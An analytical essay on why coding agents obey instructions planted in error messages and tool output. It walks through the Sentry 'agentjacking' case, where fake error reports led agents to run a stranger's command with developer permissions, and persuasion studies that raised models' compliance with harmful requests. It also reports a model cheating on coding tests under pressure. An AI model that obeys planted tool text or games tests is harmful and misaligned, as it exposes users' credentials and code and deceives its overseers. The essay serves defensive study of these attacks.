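# Why coding agents obey instructions embedded in error messages and tool output

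## How a coding agent reads errors and other tool output

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. The tools are programs that read files, search code, run terminal commands or query outside services, and the model chooses which to use at each turn. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used examples of coding agents. Tool output is any text that a tool returns to the model, such as the contents of a file, the result of a test run, a log or an error message. Like a programmer, an agent needs this text to decide what to do next. But some of the text comes from strangers, and agents often follow instructions in it that their users never gave.

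### From request to action

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* follows a request through Copilot Chat, an assistant inside the code editor VS Code. A user asks what is in an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. The editor sends the model the question along with relevant files from the open project, some context about the user and a description of every available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the input for it. The model cannot fetch anything itself, so the editor runs the tool, adds the returned text to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer.

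A repair job may repeat this loop dozens of times, and after the first turn the newest text in the model's context is usually tool output rather than something the user wrote.

In GitHub's example, the agent received the issue through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and returning the tools' output. With a few lines of configuration, a developer can use MCP to connect an agent to bug trackers, monitoring services and databases. The same agent can often use a command line too. Much of the danger comes from this combination, because the agent can read text through one tool and act on it with another.

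Every message in the conversation has a role, a label that shows whether it came from the system (the standing instructions of whoever built the agent), the user, the model or a tool. VS Code keeps the messages separate in the data it sends, but GitHub explains that the server merges them into a single text prompt. Special markers at the boundaries between messages preserve the labels, and the model reads the markers and contents as one long sequence.

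The commentary *Agentjacking* (2026) compares this to the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, the website pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterized queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the user's input as code. Language models have no equivalent. *Agentjacking* slightly overstates the problem by claiming that nothing marks the parts of a prompt as different, since role markers do. But role markers affect a model's behavior only as much as it was trained to follow them, which may be less than the designers hoped.

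Developers try to teach agents an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and tool output is treated as information rather than as commands. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to email a file to somebody, the agent should summarise the page without sending the email. GitHub likewise says it intends the user's request to be treated as "instructions" and the tool's output as "data".

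Ranking the user above tool output works as a rule for conflicts, but it helps much less when the output contains advice that fits what the user wanted. A user who writes "fix the build" has in effect asked the agent to find out what is wrong and do whatever that requires, and the agent finds out by reading tool output. An agent that runs a command from an error message therefore seems to be carrying out the user's request, and has not obviously ranked the tool above the user.

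### Two error messages

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project to build. The agent runs the build, which fails with a message that a charting library is missing and that installing it will fix the problem. The agent installs the library, and the next build succeeds. This was the right thing to do. The developer would have done the same, and would have been annoyed if the agent had refused.

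Now suppose the developer asks the agent to look into an error in a tracker that accepts reports from the public. A stranger has written in the report that a package is missing and that installing it will solve the problem. No program ever failed that way, and the stranger owns the package, so installing it can run the stranger's code on the developer's machine. Yet the sentence has the same form as the earlier one, arrives under the same tool label, and is just as relevant to the request.

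The two messages differ in provenance, meaning where a text actually came from rather than where it appears to come from. An agent can sometimes check this. For example, the project's own files may already list the charting library as required but not mention the stranger's package. Often the check is inconclusive, because real fixes sometimes require new packages. Barak Sternberg of the security company Tenet argued in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that telling a legitimate installation from a malicious one takes knowledge of the particular business, and that no AI developer is in a position to have that knowledge.

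Visible signs of where text came from can also mislead an agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examined a common workflow in which an agent reads a public discussion of an error, picks out the fix that a project maintainer recommends, and runs it. The agents did use information about who had written a comment, but the researchers found a way to falsify it and confirmed that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

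The stranger's report is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions for the model into content it will read while doing a task for someone else. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), a study of how to trace such attacks afterwards, describes how malicious data enters an application through the value a call returns and spreads from there. It identifies the entry point as a specific call on a specific line of the application's code. An error message reaches the agent as a returned value, just as a web page or a file does.

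Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If an agent runs the planted command in 20 of 50 trials, the rate is 40%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt and as a success. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of malicious code repositories, uses a strict standard. The researchers put a secret in a sealed test environment, monitor all outgoing traffic, and count a success only when the secret reaches a mock server. They record separately whether the agent alerted the user, because an agent can notice an attack without stopping it.

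A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that an agent works well, because an agent that ignored all tool output would score zero and repair nothing. AgentDojo, a set of tests that *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) uses as a point of comparison, therefore measures whether the agent completes its real task as well as whether the attack succeeds.

A coding agent has to follow some of the advice in error messages to be useful, but following all of it is unsafe. An agent can use an error report as evidence of where a program failed without running a command that the report contains. *Agentjacking* therefore goes too far when it argues that there is no point connecting an agent to an error tracker if the agent is told not to trust what the tracker returns. Still, evidence and commands are hard to separate in practice. "This package is missing" states a fact, but to an agent with orders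 to fix the build, it also implies the next step. Any workable policy needs a criterion for which advice the agent should follow.

### The Sentry case

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends a report to Sentry, and the site's developers read it later. The page has to include a key that lets any browser submit a report, so the key is public by design and grants only write access. Sentry also offers an MCP server that gives AI tools "direct access to issues, errors, projects". A developer's agent that uses this server can therefore read text submitted by anyone on the internet.

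On June 9, 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described a test in which researchers submitted fake error reports containing a command and imitating Sentry's advice on how to resolve an error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the fake report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. The command started a Tenet test program that checked which credentials it could reach and reported back. A real attacker could have taken cloud keys or gained access to private code. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack*, it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique outside research.

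In GitHub's tests from May 2025, models often did not follow planted instructions until the tester disguised them. Tenet's reports looked like a diagnosis and contained nothing that resembled an attempt to take over a model.

Tenet Security's three headline figures measure different things. The largest, 2,388, counts organisations with a public key that would accept a fake report. Many of them may have no agent connected to Sentry, or none with permission to run commands, so the figure counts potential targets rather than successful attacks. The second figure is stronger evidence because it counts cases where code ran. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on the fake reports, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

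The third figure is a success rate of 85%, but it is unclear what it is a share of. The Hacker News (2026) gives it as a rate "against injected errors", from tests on over 100 organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, also reports over 100 real-world targets and applies the 85% to several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies the rate to Claude Code alone, which the other accounts do not support. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes the hundred or so companies as those whose assistants ran the test code, so it counts successes rather than targets. At a rate of 85%, a hundred successes would mean about 118 attempts, while a hundred targets would mean about 85 successes. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts.

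Tenet's test program reported back only when it ran, so Tenet would have received nothing from an agent that read the fake report and ignored the command, or from one that never opened the report. Calculating a success rate requires a count of the failures, and researchers can count those only where they can watch the agent. The 85% most likely comes from trials that Tenet could observe in full, and means roughly that agents under test ran the command in 85% of the cases where they retrieved a fake report. That would still be a very high rate, but it would not be the chance that an attack on a given company succeeds, and the commentary *Agentjacking* has no basis for telling its readers that a fake report has an 85% chance of hijacking their Claude Code.

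Tenet also reported, according to Muncaster, that agents ran the planted command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This is the most puzzling part of the case, because the instruction hierarchy ranks a system prompt above tool output, so the agents should have followed the warning. The press accounts give no separate attack success rate for agents with the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning had no effect or just too little. Sternberg told TechSpective that when an agent encounters what looks like a real problem, it treats the fix as the result of its own investigation and so doesn't apply the instruction about outside data. That is a conjecture about what happens inside the model. The tests recorded whether a command ran, and the results are consistent with other explanations as well as Sternberg's.

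Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings because it specialises in the security of AI agents. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch eight days after the post appeared. The post's conclusion that "the only place left to catch it is at the agent's runtime" suits Tenet's business, but it is overstated, since requiring a person to approve each command or restricting the network connection could also stop the attack. Tenet's interest gives little reason to doubt that the agents ran the code, particularly since *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found a related weakness in some of the same products. It is a reason to rely more on the finding that agents complied than on the percentage that did.

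Tenet informed Sentry on June 3. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix its root cause, which it described as "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's tests. *Agentjacking* points out that this account comes entirely from Tenet, and Sentry had issued no statement of its own when that commentary appeared. Sentry's position has some technical basis, because it has to accept reports from any visitor's browser and a genuine error message can contain almost any text, including commands. The filter doesn't stop attacks that use different wording.

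The service that carries error reports may be unable to tell genuine reports from planted ones, so planted instructions can reach the agent. There are three main explanations for why the agent follows them. One is that models learned from human writing to defer to messages that sound authoritative or urgent, as people do when they fall for a phishing email. Another is that models misidentify the source of a text because they judge it by how the text sounds instead of by its role label. The third is that developers build coding agents to act on error text, so an agent that runs a planted fix is doing its ordinary job on false information.

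## What authority and urgency do to people in phishing studies

Coding agents may have learned deference from human writing, an explanation that relies on a comparison with people who fall for phishing. Phishing messages imitate a trustworthy sender to make the reader click a link, open a file or give up a password. The comparison only helps if authority and urgency make people comply, and laboratory and workplace studies have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

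An authority cue is wording or formatting, such as a chief executive's signature, that presents a message as coming from someone the reader ought to obey. An urgency cue is a statement that the reader must act soon or that delay will have bad consequences.

### Lists of persuasion principles

Most of this research starts from six principles of influence proposed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to earlier commitments (consistency), copy others (social proof), obey authority figures (authority), agree to requests from people they like (liking) and value things more when they are scarce (scarcity).

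Urgency is not a separate principle on this list, and researchers often count a deadline as scarcity. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) does this, giving the example of an email that threatens to restrict a customer's account unless the customer updates it within 48 hours. Because the email combines a deadline with a threat, an effect attributed to scarcity may be an effect of fear.

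Stajano and Wilson drew up a separate list from their study of scams. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) lists its seven principles as distraction, social compliance, herd, dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time. Social compliance is close to Cialdini's authority, and time pressure is a separate principle. Ferreira and colleagues later merged both lists and a third into five principles for phishing. According to *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), their version of distraction covers urgent needs, scarcity, strong emotions and possible gains or losses, because a person preoccupied with any of these may overlook other things that matter to the decision.

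Several researchers have counted how often phishing emails use each principle. Ferreira and colleagues found distraction the most common, followed by authority and a group of tactics related to liking. These counts show what attackers try, which may differ from what works. Honest senders also use these principles, as when a real bank sets a deadline or signs a letter with a job title. Van der Heijden and Allodi warn that the principles may be of little use for telling genuine messages from fraudulent ones.

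### Authority

People who are more obedient to authority seem to be easier to deceive. *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022) cites a study of 612 people by Workman that found this. However, the study compared people with one another, so it doesn't show that adding an authority cue to a message changes how anyone responds to it.

Two field experiments that varied the message reached opposite conclusions about authority. In *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people and found authority the least effective technique. People were more vulnerable to messages that left them a lot of choice, unlike an order. Halevi and colleagues found authority the most effective technique.

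Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, tried to resolve this conflict in a laboratory. They asked 121 students at an Australian university to rate how safe it was to click the link in each of 12 emails. The emails were genuine, generic phishing or spear phishing, which an attacker writes for a particular person or group. Within each type, one email used authority, one used scarcity, one used social proof and one used none of these. The spear-phishing emails differed from the genuine ones only in the link, and the researchers told the students that they could hover over a link to see where it led.

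The students judged the link safe in 77% of genuine emails, 71% of spear phishing emails and 37% of generic phishing emails. When the emails used authority, the students could not tell spear phishing from genuine email. They scored 0.5, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

Butavicius and colleagues conclude that authority was the most effective strategy, but their numbers support a weaker claim. Scarcity scored 0.51, practically the same as authority. Students rated authority emails as safer than those using scarcity or social proof, but not significantly safer than emails with no strategy. The study also used only one email for each combination of type and strategy, so some other feature of that email could explain its rating.

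In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018), Williams, Hinds and Joinson examined nine simulated spear-phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click when the email contained authority cues. With so many employees, the click rate for each email is very precise, but the study compares only nine emails, which may have differed in many ways besides authority.

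*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in a workplace study. Throughout 2024, the researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. They built the emails from 31 templates, each coded for emotions, personal details, apparent source, authority and urgency. Employees did something unsafe, such as clicking a link or submitting information, in 5.1% of cases. Neither authority nor urgency had a meaningful relationship with unsafe actions (p > 0.7), although the sample was large enough to detect very small correlations.

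This is weaker evidence against an effect of authority than it looks. The researchers coded about three-quarters of the templates as authoritative, including an invitation to a Zoom webinar and a delivery notice from DHL. Few people would read either as an order, so we can infer little from the study about how people respond to a direct instruction from a senior manager.

Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees had become used to authority and urgency. If so, their resistance probably came from experience before the study, because all the cues tested lost their effect at a similar rate during it. If the study's training had taught people to resist authority and urgency in particular, those cues should have weakened faster than the others.

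Van der Heijden and Allodi studied more than 80,000 real phishing emails that customers of a large European bank had reported. They used a language-processing model to count words associated with each of Cialdini's principles, then compared the counts with visits to the fraudulent sites. Authority, which in these emails usually meant references to national or European law, had no evident effect on clicks. They think this is because a bank already has authority over its customers, so an attacker who impersonates the bank gains little by adding more. If that is right, studies of wording may underestimate the effect of authority, because some of it comes from the apparent sender.

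### Urgency

The best evidence for urgency comes from the bank study. Emails with more scarcity words attracted more clicks, about 2% more for each additional word. But van der Heijden and Allodi could link clicks to only a few dozen emails, and their regression used 38. They also did not know how many people had received each email. When they resampled the data, the plausible range for the scarcity effect reached zero.

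Other results give less support for urgency. *Creative Persuasion*, which examined phishing emails written by its participants, found that an authoritative tone was among the most successful strategies but that deadlines did not predict success. In the year-long workplace study, an urgent request for a quick approval succeeded 10.6% of the time, while an urgent alert that the reader's information was on the dark web fooled nobody. The alert went to only two of the study's 30 groups, so its true success rate may not be zero, but urgency alone is clearly a poor predictor of whether an email will succeed.

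Urgency can also make an email seem suspicious. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, list time pressure and threats among the known signs of phishing. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also reports that people find emails using authority or scarcity more suspicious than emails using liking. A deadline may push some readers to act and make others suspicious, so an average over both groups could show no effect.

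Pooling the experiments might settle some of these disagreements, but many phishing studies do not report enough data. In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma (2021) reviewed 82 studies of age, gender, technical background, training and warnings, and could not calculate the effect size for 45 of them.

### Whether the message fits the reader's work

In the experiment by Butavicius and colleagues, the type of email mattered more than the persuasion strategy. Students were almost as likely to trust links in spear-phishing emails as links in genuine emails, but much less likely to trust links in generic phishing emails. In the generic emails, every persuasion strategy made the link look less safe than using no strategy. The researchers suggest that pressure without a believable context is a sign of bad intent.

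The year-long study supports the same conclusion, though its correlations need cautious interpretation. The cues most strongly correlated with unsafe behavior were appeals to altruism (0.070), an apparently internal source (0.060) and personal details (0.046). These correlations are tiny, and the analysis treats thousands of emails as separate tests even though the cues varied across only 31 templates.

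Two widely used templates probably account for much of the result. One asked employees to update their personal information for the human resources department, and the other was the request for a quick approval. Both combined altruism, an internal source and personal details, and succeeded more than 10% of the time. A third template had the same three features but succeeded only 0.8% of the time. It asked "Can you assist me with this?" and gave no specific reason to act, whereas the other two asked for ordinary office tasks.

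The most successful template imitated a notification from Jira, a program teams use to track bugs and tasks. It told employees that someone had mentioned them in a numbered issue, and 36% of recipients did something unsafe. Only two groups received it, perhaps 90 people, so the exact rate is uncertain. The message contained no urgency cue and looked like something many recipients would see on a normal working day.

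*Creative Persuasion* also found that notifications and messages reporting a failure were among the most successful strategies. This may be the closest result in the phishing literature to the fake error reports in the Sentry case, since a failure gives the reader a reason to act without being told to.

People's own explanations for clicking support the importance of fit. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (2017), Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent over 1,200 students a message from a non-existent person with a link to non-existent party pictures. Of those who received it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% on Facebook. The most common reason people gave for clicking was curiosity (34%), followed by the message fitting what they expected (27%). People don't always know or truthfully report why they clicked, but the difference in click rates between email and Facebook doesn't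 depend on self-reports.

Authority and urgency therefore seem to have modest effects that vary with context, and a plausible context can be enough to deceive people without either. If adding "URGENT" to a message makes no difference in an experiment, its readers may still be easy to deceive.

### How the cues could work, and what they require

Psychologists often explain why people fall for phishing with a theory that people process messages in two ways. They can examine the content and the evidence for it carefully, or they can rely on surface cues, such as a logo or a job title, which saves effort but leads to more mistakes. On this view, an authority cue works because the reader accepts the title as a reason to comply without checking whether the sender holds it.

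Butavicius and colleagues tested part of this by giving their students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how impulsively people make decisions. Less impulsive students rated the links in fraudulent emails as less safe (correlations of −0.30 for generic phishing and −0.23 for spear phishing), but they rated genuine links no differently. This suggests they were better at spotting fraud, not just more suspicious. But the correlations are modest, and the test measures a general tendency rather than how a student read a particular email. Molinaro and Bolton cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which cognitive effort did not significantly affect whether people detected phishing.

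Any reader that gives weight to how a message looks or sounds can be misled by those surface cues, including a language model with no deadline or boss. The reason differs, because people use the cues as shortcuts to save effort, while a model processes every word of its input whether or not it then checks the source.

Habit is a second mechanism. *Many Phish in the 𝒞* (2018), which proposes a mathematical model of how people handle email, argues that a well-made spear-phishing message "simply does not attract critical evaluation". In that model, people sometimes weigh the costs and benefits of opening an email, but a message that looks like part of their normal work triggers a routine instead. This would explain why the fake Jira notification worked without urgency. People form such habits over years of similar messages, and an agent's training could produce an equally regular response to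 familiar kinds of text.

Findings about time pressure in people are harder to apply to models. A person with a deadline has less time to check a message, and worrying about missing the deadline uses up attention. The human evidence is indirect, because the laboratory study tested emails that mentioned limited time or places but did not limit the students' own time. A developer may limit how long an agent can work, but a one-hour deadline in an error report doesn't change that limit.

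Fear of punishment depends most on the reader's circumstances. Van der Heijden and Allodi define authority partly by the possibility of punishment for disobeying, and an employee who ignores a manager or a customer who ignores a bank may have something to lose. This fear requires someone with power over the reader and a reader who cares about the consequences. A coding agent has no salary or bank account to lose. If a threat in an error message still changes what the agent does, there must be another explanation, perhaps the many examples of people obeying threats in its training text.

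## First view: models learned deference from human text

Robert Cialdini and other researchers now apply his principles of influence, which underlie most phishing research, to language models. Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that models are "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure much as people do, even though they have no human body or experience.

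OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes a similar comparison for agents, calling prompt injection a kind of social engineering and likening it to phishing. In March 2026 OpenAI added that the most effective real-world attacks used social engineering tactics. It therefore compares an agent to a customer service worker whom outsiders may try to deceive, and tries to limit the damage when they succeed. This is evidence about which attacks work, but it doesn't explain why. A planted instruction written like a scam may exploit a weakness that the model learned from people, or it may just be harder to distinguish from ordinary text.

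### The argument from training data

On this view, models learn deference by predicting human writing, which is full of people who defer to experts and hurry to meet deadlines. Developers then train the models on human approval, which strengthens these patterns. If this is right, cues that make people comply should also work on models.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a pilot study, gives the most specific version of this view. They argue that in human text, titles and credentials often come before words like "should" and "must", so a title in a prompt may make a compliant reply more probable. Similarly, language about scarcity often appears near phrases such as "act now". On this account, a model can learn to respond to these cues by learning what usually comes next, without any respect for experts or sense of time.

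The researchers did not count how often these patterns occur in training data. Human writing also contains much security advice and many stories about scams, in which an urgent demand from a stranger is a reason to refuse. The first premise is surely true, but it isn't enough to predict which of these patterns a model will follow.

The second premise has better evidence. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested whether models get their cognitive biases from pre-training, when they learn to predict text, or from later training on example instructions and answers. They took two open models with different patterns of bias and trained each on the instruction data made for the other. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Models with the same pre-training resembled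 each other more than models with the same instruction data did. However, the models were small and old, and the study did not single out authority or urgency. Both models had also learned from human text, so the comparison can't show what a model trained on something else would do.

The third premise is the weakest. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) suggested that instruction and human feedback data might contain biased patterns, but did not establish where the biases came from. When Itzhak and colleagues compared three biases before and after instruction training, all three grew stronger in one model. In the other, one grew stronger and two moved in the opposite direction. Their experiment also varied the example answers rather than people's ratings of answers, so it did not test the effect of human approval. Developers also use later training to teach refusals and the instruction hierarchy,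 both of which should make a model less deferential to the wrong people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a fuller account of how human patterns could survive later training. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The model then behaves roughly as that character would. They cite research on models' internal activity that found the assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters.

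This account predicts deference only if the selected character is deferential. A competent engineer follows a compiler's advice but hesitates to run a stranger's command, and a model that simulated such an engineer well would do the same. The account is also hard to refute because Marks and colleagues treat strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failures to play the character well rather than as evidence against their view. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

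### The persuasion experiments

The main evidence that the cues work on models is a study by Meincke and colleagues, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They tested GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, all with step-by-step reasoning switched on. In each conversation, the researchers asked a model for help making one of six regulated substances. They chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a first round of tests, so that a cue could have an effect.

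The researchers tested Cialdini's six original principles and a seventh, unity, which appeals to a shared identity. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. A language model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. The compliance rates include partial answers, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026).

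Across all the conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

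The most impressive result is that compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly so in 19. But commitment accounts for about a third of the total gain, which pulls up the average. Authority and scarcity, the principles closest to the cues in a fake error report, added 10 and 9 points.

The pilot had found much larger effects. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model without a reasoning step, to insult the user or explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. It complied in 33.4% of control conversations and 72.1% of persuasive ones. When they repeated the pilot with the larger GPT-4o, compliance rose only from 23% to 33%, even after they excluded cases in which it had no room to change.

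Meincke and colleagues conclude from the newer study that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Their results show that reasoning did not remove it. They did not run the same models with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show whether reasoning reduces it.

### What the prompts changed

The authority prompt cast the model as a chemistry student who saw Marie Curie and an unknown woman standing nearby. In one version Curie came over and asked the question, and in the other the unknown woman did. Both versions named Curie, so her name alone can't explain the difference in compliance. But she gave no order and had no power over the student. The model might also have inferred that a great chemist had a legitimate use for the answer, or that a scene with someone who died in 1934 must be fiction, and either inference would raise compliance without any deference.

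The scarcity prompt is more relevant to coding agents because it looked like machine-generated text. The user's message was a request to an imaginary service, written in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The persuasive version included a status field showing that a reboot had begun, with a countdown of about 82 seconds. It contained no plea or threat. Coding agents often read status fields like this in tool output, so the 9-point gain is the closest this study comes to testing urgency in an error message.

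The control version had no status field. The countdown may have created urgency, or the extra field may have made the request look more like real traffic between programs. A control with a status field reporting normal operation would have separated these explanations.

The researchers also had to disguise the countdown by burying the reboot time in a long list of dull data. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they do the opposite and compliance plummets. This reaction resembles the mixed human response to urgency. The 9 points therefore measure the effect of a carefully hidden cue, and an error report marked "URGENT" might reduce compliance.

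Models are sensitive to wording in general, which makes any single cue hard to interpret. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini answered the plain question about lidocaine 0.7% of the time. It answered 99.9% of the time when the user first remarked that humans are impressive compared with other animals and then asked for a favour. Both were control prompts, so a change that the researchers did not intend as persuasion raised the response rate about as much as their strongest persuasion principle did.

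Matched controls reduce this problem but don't remove it, because each principle had only one basic pair of prompts. Hundreds of repetitions give a precise rate for one wording but reveal little about other wordings of the same principle. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to rank the principles.

A better test of the human-text account would vary the source of the social pressure. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if people recommend it in a survey, while a survey of AIs has no effect. The account predicts this, since most training text is about people following other people. But Dolan's article gives no figures, and a result from the pilot suggests that AI behavior can also have an effect. GPT-4o mini complied with a request for an insult 96% of the time when told that 92% of language models had done so, compared with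 90% when the figure was 8%.

### From a user's request to a tool's output

In these experiments the cues came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey within limits. A planted instruction comes from a tool, which ranks lower in the instruction hierarchy, so the same cue might have less effect in an error message. It might also have more effect, if the model detects persuasion less reliably in technical text. Finding out would require experiments that place the cues inside tool output.

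Meincke and colleagues also measured a different outcome, how often a model broke a rule against giving dangerous information. The Sentry case involved no such rule, because running commands is part of a coding agent's normal work. An authority cue can't make an agent more likely to run a command it would have run anyway.

Tenet's fake reports imitated Sentry's own advice, which could count as an authority cue. Showing that the imitation mattered would require a second set of reports with the same command but none of Sentry's formatting. Without that comparison, the high success rate is equally consistent with agents deferring to authority or acting on any plausible fix.

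The persuasion results may still matter for agents, though a single message can't show how. Commitment, in which the model first answered a similar but easier question, had the largest effect. A coding agent on a long repair job may have followed a dozen suggestions from tool output before it encounters a planted one. If earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely, ordinary debugging could make the agent more vulnerable to the attack. The 2026 study did not test this.

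In December 2025, The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objected to comparing prompt injection with phishing. It argued that phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure in people, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. This division is too sharp, because a technical system can acquire a human-like weakness from its training data. But the objection is right that susceptibility to persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored all cues of authority and urgency could still mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user.

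### A human response without a human mechanism

If models had absorbed human social responses wholesale, other well-known persuasion techniques should also work on them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they actually wanted. The technique has a small but reliable effect on people.

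Jordan asked nine models to make a sweeping negative judgement about a class of institutions, such as a full ranking presented as objectively correct. After the model refused, Jordan asked it to name just one institution as a matter of opinion. Making the large request first raised compliance with the small one on four Anthropic models. The effect was largest on Opus 5, which answered the small request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the large one. The technique lowered compliance by 15.5 to 23 points on three other models and made no clear difference on the remaining two.

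All three models from the PNAS study were among the nine, and none showed the human pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly. The two studies used different requests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that "parahuman" is too broad a label for models that respond to some human techniques but not others.

Jordan proposes that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply. A model that refused to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, whereas one that refused to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter version. None of the 5,400 replies in this condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, so it is unlikely that the drops came from models recognising the trick. Jordan infers all this from behavior alone. The same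 idea could explain the commitment result, since a model that has just answered one question may answer the next because the conversation so far makes an answer likely, without any wish to appear consistent.

There is also evidence for a mechanism closer to the human one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. The pattern for "desperate" makes words such as "urgent" more likely. Anthropic's summary of the research, published under the same title (2026), reports that this pattern grew stronger each time the model failed at a programming task. It also appeared when the model was running out of tokens, the units that measure how much text it can process. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more often on coding tests it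 couldn't pass honestly, while strengthening the pattern for "calm" made it cheat less.

The model apparently acquired these patterns in pre-training, so the result is direct evidence that something learned from human text can change how a model writes code under pressure. It partly counters the objection that urgency can't affect an agent with nothing to lose. But in the coding tests the pressure came from the model's own failures, and the model responded by cheating, not by obeying a stranger. The tests don't show whether an urgent sentence in an error report would have a similar effect. Sofroniew and colleagues also caution that these patterns may work quite differently from human emotions.

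A model can therefore respond as a person would for reasons that are only partly human, or not human at all. Itzhak and colleagues score a bias by comparing a model's answers to a prompt with and without a biasing element. This comparison doesn't require a human mechanism, but it measures bias only if the added element shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a 90% survival rate is the same as a 10% mortality rate, so a model that prefers a treatment when it is described the first way has made a mistake.

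Compiler messages are more reliable than messages from strangers, so an agent that gave both equal weight would do its job worse. Deferring to an authority cue, such as a message's apparent source, is a bias only when the agent trusts the cue more than its reliability justifies, for example when anyone could have forged it. Urgency is a clearer case of bias. A countdown is not evidence that a command is safe, so an agent is biased if a countdown makes it more willing to run the command.

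## Second view: models mistake who is speaking

A model can also follow a planted instruction because it mistakes the text for a message from its user. The text then doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, since following the user's instructions is the model's job. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that prompt injection in general works this way. The paper uses "role confusion" to mean that a model judges who is speaking by how text sounds, then gives the text the authority of the role it sounds like.

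On the second view, a model mistakes a tool's message for the user's and follows an instruction that it would be right to follow if the user had written it. On the first view, the model may correctly identify the tool as the source and still give the message too much weight. If the second view is correct, changing a message's style should greatly affect whether the model follows it, even when the argument stays the same.

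### How a role probe works

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or part of one). Ye and colleagues wanted to use the hidden state h_t of a token t to learn which role the model assigns to that token.

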